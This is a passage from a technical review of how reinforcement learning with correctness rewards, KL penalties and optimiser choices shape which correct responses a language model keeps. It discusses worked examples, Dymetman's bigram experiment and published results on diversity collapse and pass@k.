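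A correct answer gains probability from resembling other correct answers and loses it from resembling wrong ones, so it can overtake a correct answer that started out more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that if the features of two responses overlap enough, the logit gap between the higher-reward response and the lower-reward one never increases, even though the training reward favours the first.

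Sharing can increase concentration too. In the two-word class where at least one word must be "yes", let p and q be the probabilities of "yes" for the two words, and let a and b be the corresponding logits. Plain policy gradient gives

da/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − q) and db/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − p)

Both logits always rise. If only the first went to infinity, 1 − p would fall like 1/t. The second logit, b, would then rise at a rate of order 1/t, which adds up to infinity over time, so b must go to infinity as well. The policy therefore converges to always answering "yes yes", at a KL divergence of −log(0.6 × 0.3) = 1.71 nats from the base model. EM and natural policy gradient stop at 0.60 nats, and the closest policy is at 0.51.

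Once the first word is always "yes", the second doesn't have to change. But until then, each time the first word fails, the second is pushed slightly towards "yes", and nothing pushes it back. Shared parameters can therefore move the result either way, depending on which responses the network represents similarly. Neither of these calculations shows which effect dominates in a language model.

### Logits for each token

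A language model also chooses its answer one token at a time, and this alone can change which answer the gradient dynamics select. Suppose the first token is "A" or "B", each with probability 0.5. After "A", the model gives one of two correct answers with equal probability. After "B", it gives a single correct answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong one otherwise. The three correct responses have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30.

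With one logit per response, plain policy gradient ends on the response that begins with "B", because it is the most likely. The result is different with separate logits after each prefix. Agarwal and colleagues give the gradient for such a policy. Each token's logit changes at a rate equal to the product of the probability of reaching the prefix, the token's probability there, and its advantage. Every response that begins with "A" is correct, so "A" has a positive advantage as long as "B" sometimes fails.

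Let g be the logit of "A" minus that of "B", and let h be the logit of the correct answer after "B" minus that of the wrong one. Dividing the speed of g by the speed of h and integrating shows that

g − exp(−g) − h + exp(−h)

stays constant during training. As h grows without limit, g must do the same. The policy therefore ends by always choosing "A", and its two answers, which have equal advantages of zero, keep their equal shares. Two responses survive, and neither began as the most likely.

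| Policy | Split among the three correct responses (%) | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 31/31/38 | 0.22 |
| Plain policy gradient, one logit per token | 50/50/0 | 0.69 |
| Plain policy gradient, one logit per response | 0/0/100 | 1.20 |

The token-level policy also approaches its limit slowly. When its success rate reaches 99%, about 87% of its responses begin with "A".

Here the policy gives more probability at the first token to the prefix that succeeds more often, and continues to do so even though the answer after "B" could become just as reliable. Plain policy gradient with token-level logits is still not a projection, but the rule that the most likely correct response wins no longer holds. The rule fits a choice at a single token better, or a choice between broad types of solution if training treats each type as a unit.

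### Normalisation, Adam and clipping

With one prompt and exact gradients, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards moves the policy faster along the same path. Near full success, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the failure rate, so the failure rate falls like 1/t² instead of 1/t. A run with a fixed number of steps will therefore usually go further towards a single answer with this division than without it.

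Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient, but separately for each parameter. Hwang and Hwang prove that, under certain conditions on the network, such rescaling does not change which policies exact-gradient training can stop at. Their lemma does not cover momentum or Adam's dependence on sampled gradients. Even if it covered them, the lemma would not identify which policy training selects under a correctness reward, because training can stop at any fully successful policy.

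When each answer has its own logit, a rough calculation suggests that Adam behaves much like natural policy gradient. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the gradient's typical size. If the gradients are exact and change slowly, every logit therefore moves at nearly the same speed, up for correct answers and down for wrong ones. The proportions among correct answers then barely change, as under natural policy gradient.

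Sampling weakens this effect. If an answer appears in only a small fraction p of the groups, its average gradient is proportional to p and its root-mean-square gradient to √p. Adam divides the first by the second, so it moves the answer's logit at a speed proportional to √p. If one rare answer is twice as likely as another, its logit therefore rises about 1.4 times as fast, compared with twice as fast under plain policy gradient. Its lead still grows, but more slowly. In a neural network, Adam rescales the updates to weights that many answers share, so this calculation does not establish Adam's effect there.

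Clipping may also slow the concentration when the algorithm takes many steps on the same samples. PPO typically clips increases in probability at a ratio of 1.2. With one logit per answer, the most likely correct answers usually reach this limit first, and the others can then catch up. If the steps continued until every correct answer reached the limit, their probabilities would all have grown by the same factor. With only one or two passes over each batch, few answers are likely to reach it. Language model training usually clips each token's ratio instead, and the argument is only suggestive for that case.

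The effect of a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update, depends on how the algorithm chooses the step. If it finds the distribution with the highest expected reward within a fixed KL(new‖old), the solution is a tilted version of the current policy, with the same proportions among correct answers. If it follows the plain gradient and shortens any step that exceeds the limit, the policy takes the same path as it would without the limit, but more slowly.

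## Does a KL penalty make training select the closest policy?

Adding a KL penalty to the reward breaks the tie between the many fully successful policies. Each prompt then has a single best policy, which is close to the filtered model when the penalty is weak. Gradient training can still miss this policy, as it did in a small experiment by Dymetman.

### The penalised objective as distribution matching

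Penalised training maximises E_q[r] − β KL(q‖π0) over policies q, where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Let p_β be the tilted distribution, so that p_β(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z the sum that normalises it. Substituting this formula into the KL divergence from p_β gives

KL(q‖p_β) = KL(q‖π0) − E_q[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p_β)

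Because β log Z does not depend on q, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(q‖p_β), whether q ranges over all distributions or only a limited policy class. In a limited class, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is the I-projection of the tilted distribution p_β onto that class.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) first defines the distribution that a language model should have, then trains the model to match it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar, Kruszewski and Dymetman, 2022) connects this approach to penalised reinforcement learning, and Dymetman cites it for the identity above. Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) lists it beside another 2022 paper, by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, that treats the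 penalised problem as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the tilted distribution as the posterior.

The penalty also changes the score that each response earns during training. Kruszewski and colleagues write the adjusted score as

r(y) − β log( π(y)/π0(y) )

A correct response whose probability has grown a lot since the start therefore scores lower than one whose probability has grown less. At the tilted distribution, all responses have the same adjusted score, β log Z, so the expected gradient is zero. If every response has its own logit, no other policy with finite logits has a zero gradient.

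In the prime-number example, policy gradient without a penalty reaches a 99% success rate. At that point "2", "3" and "5" make up 4%, 79% and 17% of the correct answers, and the lead of "3" over "2" is still growing. Adding a penalty then with a β of about 0.021 would stop the lead from growing, and a larger β would shrink it.

### What happens as the penalty gets weaker

For a base success rate s, Dymetman gives the β whose tilted distribution has a success rate of μ:

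β = 1 / [ log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − s)/s) ]

Reaching a 90% success rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.455 if it succeeds half the time. If the base model succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite, because the best policy is the base model itself. Dymetman concludes that researchers should specify the target μ instead of β. The same β sets different targets for different base models, which makes the results hard to compare.

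A β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by exp(10), or about 22,000. This raises the target success rate to 99.96% from a base rate of 10%, and to 96% from a base rate of 0.1%, but only to 18% from a base rate of one in 100,000. So for most prompts, the target is close to the filtered model even with this fairly strong penalty.

As β goes to zero, the tilted distribution converges to the filtered model. KL(filtered‖tilted) equals −log μ, so at a target of 90% it is only 0.105 nats. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) treats this filtering as a known result and warns that shares pooled over many prompts can change even if the proportions on each prompt stay fixed, because training changes how much each prompt contributes to the pool. In its test environment, this effect alone moved a pooled share by 0.057.

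Setting β to exactly zero removes the target, and every fully successful policy is again equally good. The result therefore depends on whether β goes to zero before or after training converges. Training to the optimum at each β and then letting β shrink toward zero gives the filtered model. In the prime-number example, plain policy gradient with β set to zero from the start ends at "always 3".

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, with large groups it increases 2 arcsin(√J) rather than J. The slope of this function grows without limit as J approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds the slope of the penalty at any β. In the prime-number example, the best penalised policy under this objective is the filtered model for every β below about 1.5. Real groups are finite, however, and once all their responses are correct, only the penalty still acts on the policy.

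### Why the filtered model cannot be the target itself

Minimising KL(trained‖filtered) directly, without the tilted distribution, gives training too little to work with because this divergence is infinite for any policy that ever errs. A policy that errs once in a billion attempts therefore gets the same infinite value as the base model. Even the tilted distribution has an infinite KL(tilted‖filtered) at every β, although it converges to the filtered model by other measures.

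With a small β, the tilted distribution ranks imperfect policies almost entirely by success rate. In the earlier table for the prime-number prompt, one policy succeeds 93% of the time and nearly keeps the base model's proportions, at a KL(trained‖base) of 0.441 nats. Another succeeds 98% of the time but answers "5" in 88% of cases, at 1.223 nats. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its KL is 0.782 nats higher, so it has the higher penalised reward whenever β is below about 0.064.

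The filtered model scores higher than both policies at any β that small, so the ranking between them doesn't matter if training can reach the filtered model. Dymetman argues that language models usually can't. Concentrating on one correct response only requires giving the right token a high probability at each step, whereas matching the filtered model requires coordinating the probabilities at every branching point. He therefore expects a small β to push a limited model towards a few correct responses, though he presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

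### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tested the prediction on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The base model's probabilities for each token are random and depend on all the tokens before it, and the verifier accepts about 35% of its sequences. The trained policies are bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before it. No bigram model can represent the filtered model, because the last token can't depend directly on the first.

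Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly because there were only 27 sequences. He ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the penalised objective for a range of β values. The entropy, in nats, measures how widely each resulting policy spreads its probability.

| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
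| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The trained model's entropy starts at about 3.1, when it is close to the base model, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. As β shrinks, the success rate approaches 1, but KL(filtered‖trained) rises to about 6.3 nats. The total variation distance between the trained and filtered models, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make them equal, settles near 0.67. The pattern was the same for eight random base models. At a β of 0.02, the models trained from them had a mean success rate of 99.6% and a mean entropy of 0.23.

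The bigram class contains policies much closer to the filtered model. One has a KL(filtered‖trained) of about 1.0 nats, the smallest in the class, and another has a total variation distance of about 0.37. The first policy succeeds only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. It matches how often one token follows another in correct sequences, but it can't make the last token agree with the first. So a low KL(filtered‖trained) does little to ensure that a policy solves the task.

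Dymetman blames the penalised objective for the collapse, but judging by his numbers, the objective seems to cause only part of it. A bigram policy that always succeeds can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences, one for each middle token. For example, a policy that copies the previous token can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions. These three sequences have about 51% of the filtered model's probability, and 000 alone has about 33%. If the copying policy keeps the base model's proportions, its KL(trained‖base) is about 1.7 nats, compared with 2.2 for a policy that always produces 000.

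Both policies always succeed, so the copying policy has the higher penalised reward at every β above zero. The limits of the class explain the loss of six correct sequences, but two more must have been lost because gradient ascent missed a better policy. The run with a β of 0.2 appears to have found roughly the right policy, since 000 has about 65% of the three sequences' total probability, the same share as in the base model.

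Dymetman reports a similar failure with a policy class that does contain the filtered model. When he let the last token depend on both earlier tokens, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. He explains that the reward's steep gradient early in training pushes the policy towards a nearly deterministic one before it gets near the filtered model. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

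With a separate logit for each token after every prefix, a nearly deterministic policy can't be a true local optimum, because the tilted distribution is the only policy with finite logits and a zero gradient. Training is probably slow to leave such a policy because the gradient that raises an abandoned token's probability is proportional to both β and that probability. When both are close to zero, the policy barely changes. The warm start helps because it keeps the other correct sequences probable while β is still large enough to stop the policy from abandoning them.

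### Objectives that target the filtered model

Reversing the arguments gives KL(filtered‖trained), which is finite for any policy that gives every correct response some probability. It is the divergence that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises, but one can also minimise it with samples from the current policy. The algorithm that *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* applied to language models, now called KL-DPG, multiplies each sampled response's ∇log π(y) by

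p(y)/π(y) − 1

where p(y) is the filtered model's probability for the response. On the first step, this ratio is 1/s for every correct response, so the expected update has the same direction as that of REINFORCE. The two then diverge, because the target of KL-DPG stays fixed.

In the prime-number example, suppose the policy has again reached a success rate of 99%, with a split of 4/79/17 between "2", "3" and "5". REINFORCE gives all three correct answers the same weight. KL-DPG gives "2" a weight of about +4.3, "5" about +1.1 and "3" about −0.4, because "3" is already more common than in the filtered model. It gives wrong answers a weight of −1.

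Kruszewski and colleagues generalise this to a family of divergences indexed by α. Their algorithm, α-DPG, uses the weight

[ (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1 ] / (1 − α)

At α = 0 this is KL-DPG. As α approaches 1, the divergence approaches KL(trained‖filtered), and the power flattens the differences between correct responses. For "2" in the example, the ratio of 5.3 becomes 2.3 at α = 0.5 and 1.002 at α = 0.999. All correct responses then have almost the same weight, as in REINFORCE. Kruszewski and colleagues prove a matching result for the divergence itself, which splits into a term for errors and a term for wrong proportions among correct responses. The error term dominates near α = 1.

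They tested the method on Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 solvable problems and held back another 200 for testing. Each run took 200 steps, with 512 proofs sampled per step, on four A100 graphics processors. The last column shows how varied the models' choices of earlier theorems were.

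| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Entropy of theorem choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

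Low values of α preserve more diversity, and high values give results like those of GRPO without a penalty. Small differences in pass@256 mean little, since one problem is half a percentage point. The model with α = 0.96 solves ten more problems than unpenalised GRPO at nearly the same pass@1, but results vary a lot between neighbouring settings, and pass@256 is only 81.5% at α = 0.97.

In Kruszewski and colleagues' runs, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, while the GRPO run that lost diversity had no penalty. They attribute the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning to the "mode-seeking" order of the KL divergence, in which the trained policy is the first argument. The penalty has that order, so their runs don't support this explanation for the penalty.

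None of these models is near its target. The filtered model would always succeed, and by Dymetman's formula, a β of 0.1 gives a target success rate above 99% on any prompt the base model solves at least 1% of the time. The penalised run gained only five points in pass@1, so over 200 steps the penalty seems mainly to have slowed the model's change. Kruszewski and colleagues say they can't yet separate the effect of the training dynamics from that of the best policy in the class, and they suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

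The method adds little computation. It needs an estimate of the base success rate s for each prompt, and an estimate from the four responses sampled during training worked about as well as one from 128 base-model samples. The base model also has to score each correct response, which unpenalised GRPO doesn't require. Variance is a larger problem, because a response's weight can be huge if the target gives it a much higher probability than the current policy does. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore cap the weights. Without the cap, training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower.

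*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes KL(target‖trained) as impractical because it requires samples from the target, and adds a squared-error term to GRPO instead. KL-DPG does not need those samples because it reweights responses from the current policy, though the reweighting adds variance. Lochab and colleagues choose a different target, an even spread over the correct responses.

### Rehearsing the base model's correct responses

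Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, apply KL(base‖trained) only to prompts that the base model usually answers correctly. Before training, they sample eight responses per prompt. If at least six are correct (seven for the Qwen models), they save a correct response, and training keeps its probability high. On all other prompts, they use the reward without a penalty. They call this method DPH-F. A variant, DPH-JS, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence based on KL.

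Since the saved responses are all correct, DPH-F in effect minimises KL(filtered‖trained) on the easy prompts, but nothing preserves the proportions among correct responses on the hard prompts. The method saves compute because the base model generates its responses once and doesn't have to run during training.

In their main test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using a dataset called Bird, and tested it on Bird and on Spider, a similar dataset it had not trained on. Greedy accuracy is the success rate when the model always picks its most probable token.

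| Method | Bird, greedy (%) | Bird, pass@16 (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| GRPO, KL(trained‖base) penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| DPH-JS, rehearsal on all prompts | 57.4 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

Li and colleagues write that the usual penalty "actively accelerates" the loss of older knowledge by narrowing the policy. On Bird, however, adding it to GRPO raised pass@16 by about four points, nearly to the level of DPH-F. In mathematics, the penalty lowered the Llama model's average pass@k from 51.8% to 49.6%, but slightly raised that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 67.7% to 68.0%. The two DPH methods did better on both models, averaging about 54% on Llama and 70 to 71% on Qwen.

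A smaller test supports their argument more directly. They built a base model that wrote queries in five styles, trained it, and sampled 32 responses to each question. With the usual penalty, most responses fell into a single style, while penalizing KL(base‖trained) instead preserved much more of the variety. They set the usual penalty's coefficient to only 0.01 because values above 0.02 slowed learning too much. The best policy at that coefficient would keep the styles' proportions among correct responses, so training must have stopped at a different policy.

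Neither order of the KL arguments is always better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two orders as penalties when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and the usual KL(trained‖base) gave better results. The paper suggests that KL(base‖trained) keeps entropy higher than is useful.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a different best policy for each of two penalties, KL(trained‖base) and KL(base‖trained). With a binary reward, both policies keep the base model's proportions among correct responses and differ only in their success rates. From a base rate of 50% and with a β of 0.1, the best policy succeeds 99.995% of the time under KL(trained‖base). It succeeds only about 95% of the time under KL(base‖trained), because that divergence grows without limit as the probability of wrong responses approaches zero.

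### Penalties in current training recipes

Published training recipes differ on whether to include the penalty. According to Dymetman, DeepSeek kept it in the GRPO objective used to train its R1 reasoning model, but researchers later dropped it because they considered it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Kruszewski and colleagues cite Dr. GRPO, ByteDance's DAPO and Mistral's Magistral as examples from 2025 that set β to zero.

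In a sweep by d'Aliberti and colleagues, the same KL coefficient β worked well on one task and badly on another. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with β from 0.001 to 0.3 and compared the results with a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training. On PantryPlan, a planning task, a β of 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, about the same as the base model's 0.91, and a pass@8 of 83%, slightly above the 80% for rehearsal. On MathIR, a mathematical task, the same β reduced pass@8 to 21%, compared with 82% for rehearsal.

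Dymetman's formula offers a possible explanation. A β of 0.3 multiplies the odds of success by only 28, so a prompt with a base success rate of 0.1% has a target success rate of 2.7%, or a pass@8 of about 20%. If the base model rarely solves MathIR problems, even perfect optimisation would leave the success rate low.

Some recipes that keep a penalty measure it from a policy other than the base model. In its small experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives GRPO a penalty of 0.04 for moving away from the policy that generated the latest samples. Without this penalty, the error rate rose during training when the reward was sparse. Such a penalty limits the size of each update, but it doesn't pull the policy back towards the base model, because its reference point moves along with the policy.

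The same paper uses a KL coefficient of 0.001 for its language-model runs on school mathematics problems. With that coefficient, the filtered model's penalised reward in the prime-number example is only 0.0008 higher than that of "always 3". An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the success rate would outweigh this difference.

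## Do trained models end near the closest policy?

Experiments on trained models support the claim that reinforcement learning ends closer to the base model than SFT does, though the size of the gap depends on which responses SFT trains on. Reinforcement learning could do this without ending at the closest successful policy. The evidence on whether it ends there is less direct, but much of it suggests that training moves the policy further than necessary.

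### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current responses and usually lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four algorithms, one for each combination of these two features, to find out which feature keeps the policy close to the base model.

| Source of responses | Only raises correct responses | Also lowers wrong responses |
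|---|---|---|
| The model as it currently stands | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one correct and one wrong. Its loss falls as the correct response's log-probability rises relative to that of the wrong one.

At the same accuracy on the chemistry questions, the on-policy algorithms, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, had moved much less in KL from the base model than the offline ones, SFT and SimPO. GRPO and SimPO also lower the probability of wrong responses, but this made little difference within either pair. Theory predicts this for the on-policy pair, because subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that training on on-policy data keeps the policy close to the base model.

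Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations less than SFT did. The comparison measured how closely each trained model preserved the base model's pattern of similarities between Wikipedia paragraphs. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

The KL results are limited evidence about the closest policy. Shenfeld and colleagues show the divergences only as plotted curves and don't compare them with the minimum that the base success rate allows. They also rely mainly on KL(base‖trained), whereas their theorem concerns KL(trained‖base). The order matters less when comparing policies with equal accuracy. On a single prompt, two policies with the same success rate have the same minimum divergence from the base, whichever order is used, so any difference in their divergences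 comes from the excess above that minimum.

A bigger problem is that the two rows of the table differ in the source of the data as well as when it was sampled, because the offline runs imitated another model's policy each time. For the SFT data, Shenfeld and colleagues filtered answers from GPT-4o, as they had filtered R1's for mathematics. SimPO used the same correct answers, along with wrong ones from another external model. In their robotics experiment, a model called RT-1 supplied the demonstrations for training OpenVLA-7B to pick up a can.

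The comparison lacks one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning from the base model. This method trains on offline data, but its target is the filtered model, so it could plausibly end at least as close to the base model as GRPO does.

The choice of data can greatly affect how far the trained policy ends up from the base model. Suppose that SFT fits one stored answer of 200 tokens perfectly, and that the base model gives each token a probability of 0.7. The trained policy's KL(trained‖base) on that question is then −200 log 0.7, or about 71 nats. If the base model answers the question correctly 30% of the time, the filtered model is −log 0.3, or about 1.2 nats, away. The actual SFT runs lasted one or two epochs (passes through the data) and would not have memorised every answer, but their labels still pulled the model towards distant policies.

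### ParityMNIST and the oracle labels

In the ParityMNIST task, a network may name any digit of the right parity. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the closest successful policy for this task and train on it. They first trained the network on 500 images of digits, with labels drawn evenly from the five correct ones, and on 500 images of clothing, which served as the older task.

They drew what they call the oracle labels from the filtered model, which they could compute exactly for each digit image.

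A simplified calculation shows how much the labels determine. Suppose the base network gets the parity right 90% of the time and splits that probability evenly among the five correct labels. A network that matched its labels exactly would then have the following divergence.

| Training labels | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|
| 0 for every even digit, 1 for every odd digit | 1.71 |
| 0 or 4 for even digits, 1 or 5 for odd digits | 1.02 |
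| Oracle labels | 0.11 |

If the base policy is even across labels, an always-correct policy is as far from it as possible when it always gives the same label. The first SFT run was trained towards such a policy, so reinforcement learning could hardly have ended further away. Ending closer than this run therefore shows little about whether reinforcement learning finds the closest policy.

SFT on oracle labels, which target the closest policy, preserved more accuracy on the clothing task than reinforcement learning did at the same accuracy on digits. It also gave the best trade-off between the two tasks of any method tested. If reinforcement learning had already reached the closest policy, the oracle labels should not have improved on it. The drop in clothing accuracy followed KL(base‖trained) very closely in this setting, so reinforcement learning had probably moved further from the base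 model than necessary.

This inference uses forgetting as evidence about KL, but two training methods could also differ in forgetting for other reasons. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried 15 learning rates and collected about 500 models per method, including checkpoints saved during training. The result also fits the gradient dynamics, since plain policy gradient preserves exact ties between correct answers but widens any small lead. Exact ties are unlikely to hold throughout, because a network trained on 500 images probably won't give five labels exactly equal probabilities on every new image.

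Shenfeld and colleagues present the oracle result as confirmation that KL predicts forgetting, and write that SFT "can surpass RL" when it has the right labels. They don't discuss the tension with their theorem, which implies that reinforcement learning should have reached the same policy as SFT on the oracle labels.

In another run, a network trained by SFT on labels from a network that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched its teacher on both tasks, within noise. SFT can therefore end where reinforcement learning ends if it imitates the same distribution. This suggests that on-policy sampling helps by supplying nearby data, which a fixed dataset can also contain.

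### What pass@k can detect

Nobody can list all the correct responses a language model could give and compute the filtered model, so researchers usually rely on pass@k instead. The KL-minimal path consists of the policies with the lowest average KL(trained‖base) for each average success rate. Training along this path multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, so no prompt's success rate falls, and neither does its pass@k for any k. If average pass@k on the training prompts falls below the base model's, the trained model is not on this path.

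However, pass@k cannot show that training stayed on the path. The policy that always answers "3" to the prime-number prompt has a pass@k of 100% at every k, although it has lost two of the three correct answers. On a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the success rate, although Lochab and colleagues describe it as capturing "coverage over distinct correct solutions". Any method that raises every prompt's success rate therefore passes the test, no matter how much it concentrates probability on some of the correct answers.

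A loss of variety lowers pass@k only when it lowers the success rate on other prompts. This can happen on new problems even if training reached the closest policy. Suppose a base model uses method A on 90% of attempts and method B on 10%. On the training problems, A always works and B works half of the time, so the filtered model uses B on 5.3% of attempts. If it uses B at the same rate on a new problem where B always works and A never does, the success rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, and pass@8 falls from 57% to 35%.

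A policy that had dropped B entirely would never solve the new problem. Lower pass@k on unseen problems could therefore come from either the closest policy or a collapsed one. Only a drop in pass@k on the training prompts would rule out the closest policy.

### Where pass@k falls

The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that the base model overtakes the trained one when both get enough attempts. They used this to argue that reinforcement learning does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can already do. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reproduce the decline but dispute that conclusion. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.)

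Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They then sampled 256 responses to each problem in four test sets. The table compares the base model, REINFORCE, and their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which trains mainly on problems that the model rarely solves. All scores are percentages.

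| Test set (problems) | Base pass@1 | Base pass@256 | REINFORCE pass@256 | BBG pass@1 | BBG pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench (675) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 37.1 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath (272) | 24.4 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 37.1 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 7.4 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

REINFORCE raised pass@1 on MATH-500 to 75.5% but lowered pass@256 on all four sets. The drop on AIME was one problem, while the drops on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath were about 66 and 23 problems. GRPO showed the same pattern on MATH-500, scoring 13 points above the base model with one attempt but below it with eight or more. Chen and colleagues ran each method only once.

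Their sampling settings may exaggerate the losses. The temperature was 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and each step allowed only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. A correct approach that training has made rare can disappear from the samples under these settings, even if the model still gives it some probability.

Most of the decline came between epochs 5 and 20, when average pass@256 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. The success rate on the training problems meanwhile kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, and stopping early reduces it. With W-RF, a variant of REINFORCE that gives correct responses less weight, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 by about two points.

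Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems in the three harder test sets. The base model solved 711 of these 976 problems at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 epochs of training, the model no longer solved 152 of those 711, but it solved 38 of the 265 the base model had missed.

Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 46% of the time. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common, and there were four losses for every gain. Among problems with at least five correct responses in one evaluation and none in the other, there were 32 losses and 3 gains, so success rates on some problems almost certainly fell.

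The evidence that training let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before is weaker. Most of the 38 gains rest on a single correct response each, and the base model would probably have solved some of those problems too in another 256 attempts. Evaluating the base model a second time would show how many gains to expect from luck.

All of these pass@k results are for problems outside the training set. On the training problems, Chen and colleagues report averages of the eight responses sampled during training. They also report that the share of problems with at least seven correct responses out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Neither figure rules out a drop in the success rate on some problems. Testing the KL-minimal claim would require many samples for each training problem before and after training.

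### Is the decline due to updates on solved problems?

Chen and colleagues argue that most updates cannot improve pass@256. If one response in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate the model almost never fails 256 times in a row. Further training on the problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. It can also concentrate the policy on a few approaches, which harms performance on other problems.

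One success in eight is weaker evidence than this calculation implies. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% yields at least one correct response in about 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%. BBG allows for this uncertainty by averaging over the success rates compatible with each result. Its default form gives about 67% of the total weight across the possible results to zero successes in eight, 23% to one, and the rest to two or three.

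An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the general argument. When they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult test sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the declines were larger at higher success rates. These runs used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group mean, so the model still learned from groups that were all correct or all wrong. Under GRPO the model learns nothing from such groups, so the results at these two extremes do not directly apply to it.

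The gradient dynamics offer one reason training on failures does less damage. With one logit per answer, lowering the logit of a sampled wrong answer raises every other logit in proportion to that answer's probability. When all the correct answers are rare, their logits barely change relative to each other, so the update roughly preserves the base model's proportions among them. Reinforcing a sampled correct answer substantially raises its logit relative to those of the correct answers that were not sampled.

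BBG's pass@256 was at least as high as the base model's on all four test sets, as we would expect if training lowered the success rate on few problems. But BBG also reduces the weight of correct responses to 0.3, so we cannot tell from these results how much choosing different problems contributed. The results also do not establish that the policy stayed close to the base model, because pass@k does not measure the relative probabilities of different correct responses.

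### Lucky guesses in the correct set

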